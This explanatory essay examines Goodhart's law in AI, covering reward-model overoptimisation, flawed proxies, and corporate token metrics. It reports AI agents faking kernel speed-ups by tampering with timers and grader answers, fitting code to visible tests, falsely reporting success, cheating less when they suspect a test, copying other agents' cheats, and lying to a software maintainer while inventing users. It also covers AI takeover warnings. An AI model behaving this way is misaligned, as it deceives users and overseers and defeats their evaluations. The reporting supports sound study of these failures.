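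They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. To measure the pressure they used the *KL divergence*, a statistical measure of how differently the optimised and the original model behave. With d as its square root, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

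Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. The score rises, peaks at d = α/2β, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, even though the small reward model's own score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

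Larger reward models and more training labels gave a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues' formula for bell-curve noise rules out a decline, so something else must have caused the decline they saw. They mainly suspected the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model goes on favouring length in answers far longer than any it has seen, even if the extra length no longer helps.

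The obvious weakness of the design is that its judge is a large model, so the experiment measures the gap between a small model and the large one but not the gap between the large one and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that human raters, too, sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. They also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which the GPT-3 models they used could not do.

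### What later work confirmed and changed

Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same decline with this approach, sometimes before the model has gone through its training data once.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and worked out that the height of the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The safe amount of optimisation also grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm itself. But this judge was also a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

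In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used collections of texts that several people had rated to predict how average human-rated quality would change as they gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores. They approximate the gain as A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula from 2022, except that B can be positive. A measures how well the proxy agrees with people overall, and B measures whether the gain speeds up or tails off. Forecasts with both terms were more accurate than forecasts from A alone, so two proxies that correlate equally well with human ratings can lead to different changes in quality as optimisation increases.

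However, they tested only up to K = 0.1. Choosing the better of two answers corresponds to a K of about 0.19, and the largest best-of-n experiment in 2022 reached about 10. The human evidence therefore supports the beginning of the curve but does not test the decline.

Quality does not always rise and then fall as a system is optimised harder against an imperfect metric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. A metric that overstates every candidate's quality by the same amount still ranks the candidates perfectly, so optimising harder against it does no harm. Wahi also describes earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality may improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover.

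*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which a legal reasoning model's accuracy, checked against true labels, seems to have declined almost from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, so a small change in behaviour can be enough to reduce accuracy if the error in the reward is close to the model's initial behaviour.

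It is less clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and by searching for word sequences with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the errors are too. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and they think future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

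A stronger optimiser can also exploit errors in the target that a weaker one would never find. In their paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, whereas an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. Under their theorem, ruling out such results in advance would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about other outcomes, except perhaps a group of similar ones, but people's preferences are probably more regular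 than that.

### Rewarding a step on the way

People want fewer outages as a means to safe and reliable power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, studies what happens when a reward treats a means as an end. Its central example has three states.

1. In the *common state* the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
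2. Success takes it to the *intermediate goal*, which costs 1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on.
3. The next move takes it to the *final goal*, which pays a large reward, and from there it returns to the common state.

Suppose ε is 1/100 and the final reward is 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the intermediate goal earns −1 per step, the worst result possible.

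If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate goal a reward of 5, a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying put earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward stays for ever, and by the designer's real standard it gets −1 per step, the worst possible score. Any mistaken reward above 0.99 has the same effect. An agent that chose between moving and staying by tossing a coin would do better, averaging about 0.48 per step by the real standard, because it would still reach the final goal now and then.

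The theorem generalises this within the three-state example. However slight the confusion of means with ends in the reward, the best policy under that reward is the worst one in reality, provided that the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

Such confusion arises easily when a system learns its reward from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a system that assumes she chooses what she enjoys will conclude that she loves vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of reward learning makes this mistake completely when people compare single steps and judge each by where it leads. They also describe an earlier experiment in which an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but stopped on the top rung and stayed there.

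The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble when a system can't often reach the final goal and can easily linger at a step that is worth little in itself. Rewarding progress can still speed up learning, and researchers have known since 1999 how to design such rewards without changing which policy is best.

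### Speed as a means

Speed is nearly always a means to something else. Customers want a quick reply because they want their problem solved soon, and a quick reply that solves nothing wastes their time. Suppose the support desk's agent receives a reward of 100 for solving a problem and 5 for each prompt reply. Solving the problem ends the conversation, and on a quiet day the agent may then wait a long time for another customer. It can get more reward by keeping the current customer talking with prompt, friendly replies.

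On a busy day, the next customer is always waiting, so a full round takes three steps instead of 102. The reward for a prompt reply would then have to exceed 50 before stalling yielded more reward. A small speed bonus that is harmless at a busy desk can therefore do serious damage at a quiet one, and a company that tests its agent only during busy periods would miss the problem.

### Where the check nearly coincides with the goal

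Hard optimisation works well when the target has almost no errors to exploit. Computer-checked proof is the best example. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a language called Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. An almost-correct proof earns nothing, however long or impressive it is. If the goal is a valid proof of that exact statement, ξ is close to zero even for the strangest candidates, so a wider search mostly improves the chance of success.

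On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean and was far too long for anyone to check by reading. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language and its mathematical library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Independent checks help because a hard search for a proof could also find a bug in a checking program.

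People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Textbooks often introduce this function as an infinite sum, but the sum has no value in the region that matters, and Lean's mathematical library assigns 0 to an infinite sum without a value. If someone defined the function by that sum alone, it would equal zero throughout the region, and Lean would accept a short "disproof" of the hypothesis. Every step would be valid, but the proof would be about a different function from Riemann's.

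This is a much smaller job than checking the proof, because people only need to read the statement and the definitions behind it. They also have to decide what else they want from a proof. Lean does not measure whether a proof helps anyone understand why the result is true.

A support desk has no comparable check, because nobody can yet write "the customer's problem is solved" as a formal statement. A company that optimises its agent hard therefore has to rely on a metric with errors the agent can exploit.

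## What AI systems do when rewarded for speed, test scores and approval

Since early 2025, developers and testers have repeatedly found AI systems producing programs whose enormous measured speed-ups were not real, even though running time seems nearly as easy to check as a proof in Lean. A tester times the program and compares its output with the right answer, but the timing can miss some of the work, and the comparison covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Users' ratings and clicks on a feed are far less complete measures.

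### Programs that only looked faster

Most of the cases involve *GPU kernels*, the small programs that do AI's heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, and few engineers can write good ones. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels. Sakana claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

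Outside users tried the kernels within days. One of them measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer traced the problem to a bug in the code. Sakana apologised in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* and acknowledged that its system had found ways to exploit the benchmark.

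Sakana's researchers later tested a kernel-writing system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of problems (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some false speed-ups were as high as 120×. Leaving out a task also removes any real improvement on it, so the difference between the averages is only a rough measure of the false gain.

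*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model. When METR asked o3 for a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that fetched the answer the grader had already worked out and interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to take almost no time. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks. On its AI research tasks, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

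METR found the cheating in two ways. Where scores had no upper limit, staff looked for implausibly high ones and read those runs. Where scores were capped at 1, a second AI model read the transcripts and flagged suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on an older model's runs. Both methods caught the same two cheats, the AI reader alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. The published rates may therefore be significant underestimates.

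False speed-ups still appear in newer benchmarks. Shetty and Jain (2025) asked models to speed up real software and found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests did not catch. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speed-ups above 1,000× from kernels that did the work once and then returned the stored result.

### When the comparison is at fault

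A speed-up can also be false without any cheating. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench's 250 problems, giving each model five attempts per problem and keeping the fastest correct kernel. Under the usual rules, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under stricter rules they ran 0.88 times as fast, making them slower than PyTorch.

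The researchers had switched on a hardware feature in PyTorch that most users could turn on with one line of code, and had tested each kernel on four sets of inputs instead of one. The extra inputs exposed cheating. One GPT-5.5 kernel had recorded a 374× speed-up by doing no work on the original inputs, for which the right answer happened to equal the input. But the extra inputs alone affected 11.6% of problems, while the fairer comparison with PyTorch alone affected 21.2% and caused most of the fall in the average speed-up, so the largest part of the apparent gain came from the slow baseline that people had chosen.

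Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which the standard benchmark doesn't measure, and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. But the model can make real improvements. Its kernels averaged a 1.63× speedup over PyTorch on problems of medium difficulty in a number format for which PyTorch uses the hardware feature by default.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) looks for false speed-ups by estimating the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job. A faster result points to either an exploit or a mistake in the estimate, so the check can catch tricks that nobody predicted. It misses false speed-ups that are slower than the estimated minimum, so the benchmark also varies the inputs, checks that nobody has altered the timer, and has an AI model read the code.

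### What the models of 2026 do

Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. When it counted cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust.

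By December 2026, models differed greatly in how often they cheated. The security company Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in which it could take an improper shortcut. In one of them, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

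Some of this improvement may depend on the model recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a pseudonymous researcher, peralice, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, against about 30% for the next best model. In one environment, it cheated in 34% of runs, but this fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

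Fable 5.2 also exploited a speed-up task with known flaws by doing an unusual amount of the work outside the timed section. The experiments took only a couple of days and the researcher calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a model with a low cheating rate may still be looking for shortcuts.

### Agents that pass the examples and fail the job

A company that buys an AI agent usually sees it handle a few examples first. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how informative such a demonstration is. In it, coding agents build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or repairing software. Ten of the 25 tasks start from nothing, ten add features to an existing agent, and five involve raising the score of an agent that already works. The main comparison used five models, each running in OpenAI's Codex software.

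For the tasks that start from nothing, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit versions of its agent and see how they score on the examples. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the builder has never seen. A run scores zero if the agent fails to start, takes too long or produces nothing readable. Otherwise, an AI judge marks the result out of 100 against a rubric drawn from the requirement.

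Of the 50 agents built from scratch, 11 finished development with a score of 90 or more on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so choosing an agent for its high score on the examples would have worked no better than choosing one at random.

The whole gap cannot be put down to gaming. The unseen cases are designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so an unfinished agent built without any gaming would also do badly. Wang and colleagues report that one of the eleven builds had its two examples written into the code. They also found that 58% of the unseen runs they traced failed a basic validity check, mostly because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Agents that scored zero on the unseen cases got 44.2 in a code review, against 45.8 for the rest, so reading the code did not reveal which agents were useless.

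The five tasks where the goal is a higher score give a fairer comparison, because the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The versions selected in these tasks gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Luck explains part of the gap, because choosing the version with the best score favours lucky ones, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. But the researchers also found that in 14 of the 25 runs, the builder had fitted its agent to the visible cases. One builder gained 59.4 points on the visible cases by sorting tasks by keyword and giving its agent prepared instructions for the categories it had seen. On the unseen cases, its agent scored 15.1 points lower than the agent it had started with.

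Visible tests are still worth having. In a smaller experiment on two of the tasks, giving builders two examples instead of none raised the unseen score by about 34 points for PDF translation and 29 for making slides. Another two examples added nothing for translation and lowered the score for slides. All these figures are noisy, since the main comparison has only one build for each model and task. In three runs of one task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

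### Code that runs and orders that are wrong

Office work offers fewer tests than programming. In April 2026, *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran) tested a coding agent in a fictional company set up in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. The agent faced 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, each with an instruction and a set of company rules. In one, it had to provide chairs for two customers within a deadline and a budget, while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. The agent ran on either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025.

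Afterwards, a checking program compared the company's database with the correct final state. It scored whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best plan, linked the records properly and followed the rules. On the easy scenarios, the agent with Claude reliably scored above 80%. On the hardest scenarios, it stopped meeting the constraints.

Some of the failures came from code that ran without error. When told to order only from American vendors, the agent searched vendor names for words such as "American", although the database recorded each vendor's country. In another scenario, it had to scrap water-damaged circuit boards. It decided they must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location that did not exist, found nothing, and concluded someone had already thrown them away. The agent almost always reported success, whatever the outcome.

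Ivanov and colleagues attribute this confidence to the feedback the agent gets. A mistake in the code produces an error message immediately, but Odoo accepts an order from the wrong vendor without an error. They suggest that training on programming has taught models to treat a task as achieved once the code runs. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and poor reasoning about business could produce the same failures. A test could make Odoo return an error whenever the agent breaks a company rule. If the agent then corrected its orders, the missing feedback would be the likelier cause.

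### Approval: the flattering update to ChatGPT

People's approval is also a proxy, and it failed on a large scale in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (both 2025).

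The ChatGPT update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-up records a person's immediate reaction to an answer, and people often like being told they are right.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had noticed that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the evaluations and the user comparison, and later called this the wrong decision.

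The live comparison was a weak safeguard because, like the new reward, it relied on what users liked in the short term. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on both. The testers' unease was the only independent evidence, and it was not quantified.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the figures look good and the problem is hard to measure. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

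### Attention: what Twitter's ranking chose

Twitter's ranking used engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, to choose which posts to show. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared its choices with a plain timeline, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. In February 2023, they collected posts from both timelines for each of about 800 American users and asked the user about them in random order, which let them compare each person's responses to the two timelines.

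The engagement ranking favoured anger and hostility. Of the political posts it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the plain timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers said the selected posts made them feel worse about that side. They slightly preferred the ranking's posts overall, but not its political posts.

That last result weakens the defence that the ranking simply gives people what they want. This seems roughly true for most posts, but for political ones, people's clicks did not match their considered opinions. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, which is another proxy. Ranking this way reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people less from the other side.

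### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many agents together that can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating passes from one agent to another. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told to stop and explain if the task was impossible, and not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, so they could pass only by breaking the rules.

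When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In these teams, 33% cheated even in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

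After that, the cheating spread quickly. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

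Vaid offers two reasons why agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat seems to give permission, and any cheat, even a rejected one, shows the agent a method that works. The AI reviewer's results support the second reason, since a rejected cheat gives no permission. The label must matter too, because agents copied the same code far more often when it was recorded as accepted.

Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting afresh removed most of the effect because the models themselves had not changed.

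In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. A separate experiment with teams found that warnings were less effective once the record had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record had not labelled the cheat.

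The headline figures need some caution because about four fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns against ranking companies by these results because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

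### A flawed reward, unclear instructions or disregard

A flawed objective is enough to explain why Twitter's ranking system does things its builders did not want, because the system has no understanding of what they intended. Unwanted behaviour in language models is harder to explain. Training may have rewarded high scores however the model got them, or the instructions may have been unclear. The model may also be able to tell, when asked, that its behaviour differs from what people want, yet behave that way anyway. A flawed reward in training could also have taught the model to disregard clear instructions.

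METR tested whether clearer instructions would reduce cheating by o3 when the scoring stayed the same. It used a task on which o3 often cheated and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

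Clear instructions had more effect in a larger experiment a year later. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Unclear instructions probably caused some of the original cheating, but the warning may also have deterred models that already understood the task. Eight models still cheated, and four of them cheated more often when given a prompt against cheating.

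Another way to test whether a model misunderstood its task is to ask it. After o3 had planned the false kernel described above, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, which is strong evidence that it had not misunderstood that task. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so the explanation can differ between tasks even for a single model. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way, which suggests that the instructions were clear enough for people.

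In one variation of Vaid's experiments, the record included a note that the test was faulty, so an agent had little reason to think anyone wanted its code to match that test. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Confusion about the test may therefore explain much of GPT-4.1's cheating but only a little of Luna's.

Researchers can test whether cheating is a habit by making sure it cannot succeed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui concludes that models learn this shortcut in training environments that do leak answers. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because Gui did not control the training. A developer could settle the question by training two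 copies of a model, one in environments that leak answers and one in environments that do not, and comparing how often each looks for leaked answers.

The evidence suggests that this cheating usually comes from a flawed reward and that unclear instructions make it worse. For o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, it also supports the view that a model can recognise what people want and still pursue a high score instead. The same seems true of Fable 5.2, which cheated less when an added line told it of a test, even though the line did not explain what would count as a proper solution.

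### Christiano's warning about training for scores

Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people would be unable to stop them. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) summarises the reasoning he shared with his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which is that training rewards a model for a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

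Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainer obstructed the agent, it lied and invented other users to apply pressure. The institute later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unconnected person did not make attacks less frequent, even though when asked separately the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

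In an interview the same month, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

The strongest reply comes from METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published before the lectures. Sol cheated openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught it misbehaving, and the company shared the incidents with METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power, would be detected too. The low rates that Gray Swan measured in December support the reply by suggesting that developers can train away at least the familiar kinds of cheating. A false speed-up is also far from a takeover,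 and none of the experiments on speed or test scores found a model trying to gain power over people.

However, METR's reassurance depends on the misbehaviour being easy to see. In the same report, METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The low rates of December 2026 are therefore good news only if models behave equally well when they do not suspect a test. Fable 5.2 did not, as its cheating rate in one environment was five times as high without the line about a benchmark.

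## What happens when organisations count AI output

Employers who buy AI tools for their staff want to know whether the tools are worth the money. They could find out with an *outcome metric*, which measures the result they want, such as fewer customer complaints. More often they have *input metrics*, which count resources or activity, such as the share of staff who use AI each week or the number of *tokens* they use. AI companies measure and charge for text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word each. Many employers also have throughput metrics, such as the number of code changes a team finishes in a week.

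Outcomes are harder to manage by than token counts, which are available for each engineer the next morning. Suppose a team at an online shop uses coding agents to rebuild the payment page so that fewer customers give up before paying. The team finishes in March, but the page faces its hardest test at Christmas. By then the shop has changed its prices, a competitor has closed, and two other teams have altered the same page. Nobody can say how much of the rise in sales came from the rebuild, let alone from the agents.

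### The tokenmaxxing episode of 2026

In early 2026 some technology executives began to treat heavy token use as the mark of a good employee. People in Silicon Valley called the resulting habit *tokenmaxxing*. In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Even if this is true, it doesn't show what an average engineer would gain by spending as much. Huang also had a financial interest in token use, since Nvidia sells chips that process tokens.

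Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built on their own initiative. Called "Claudeonomics", it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that could have cost Meta over $1.4 million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The creator took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked for this.

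Amazon's Kirorank scored staff on their activity on Kiro, its platform for programming with AI. In May, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after management complained that staff used AI too little.

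Employees had built this leaderboard too. Amazon shut it down on 29 May, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The official announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were the cheating and the cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

The official reason makes some sense. Gil Luria, an analyst who found the competition unhealthy, also told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without some incentive. If the purpose is to get people to try a tool, counting their use is a fairly direct measure at first. But a leaderboard also rewards people who already use the tool every day for running it overnight on a pointless task, which teaches them little. Amazon's target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week avoids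 this problem, because each developer counts once, however many tokens they use.

The episode also shows that a metric can become an objective without a formal incentive. Amazon had explicitly kept token use out of performance reviews, but employees still felt pressure from status and from their guesses about what managers wanted.

In June, after the bills had arrived, Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had not limited its employees' use.

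In late July, the Associated Press article *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain said her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays an unplanned $4 million a month. Many companies wanted software that sends easy requests to cheaper models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared token counts to lines of code, a measure that software companies once used to judge programmers but later abandoned.

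Most companies never had this problem. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of firms spend that amount, while the median firm spends $11.38 per employee per month. The companies that pulled back may not have started measuring outcomes. A cap limits the cost of waste, but it is still a rule about tokens, so it restricts a useful overnight run as much as a useless one.

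### Amazon's memo of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers, introduced by one of its most senior engineers (Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The memo accompanied a new guideline on what the company expects of a software engineer. The guideline focuses on results for customers, the business and the team, because Amazon's engineering leaders expect any description of good AI practice to look out of date within a year.

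The leaders write that people are best judged by long-term outcomes, but that these come late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes used token counts, adoption of AI tools, or the number of code changes and reviews. The leaders call these metrics "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". They warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make the software more complicated, and they rely on engineers' sense of ownership to prevent this.

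Amazon's leaders then defend the metrics, saying the company has found that its input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that they expect this to continue for some time. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes their explanation that teams that have embraced AI the most are delivering more, while teams and individuals who are not adopting AI or increasing their output metrics are falling behind. The leaders conclude that it is appropriate to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career and the organisation's performance.

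A metric can be badly flawed and still be informative, so the criticism and the defence don't contradict each other. But the leaders start with long-term outcomes and end with "outputs" and "delivery", which are closer to throughput. If teams that use more tokens also ship more software, that doesn't show whether Amazon's customers are better off. The explanation is also partly circular, since a team that fails to increase its output metrics will by definition fall behind on them. The leaders also give no figure for the correlation.

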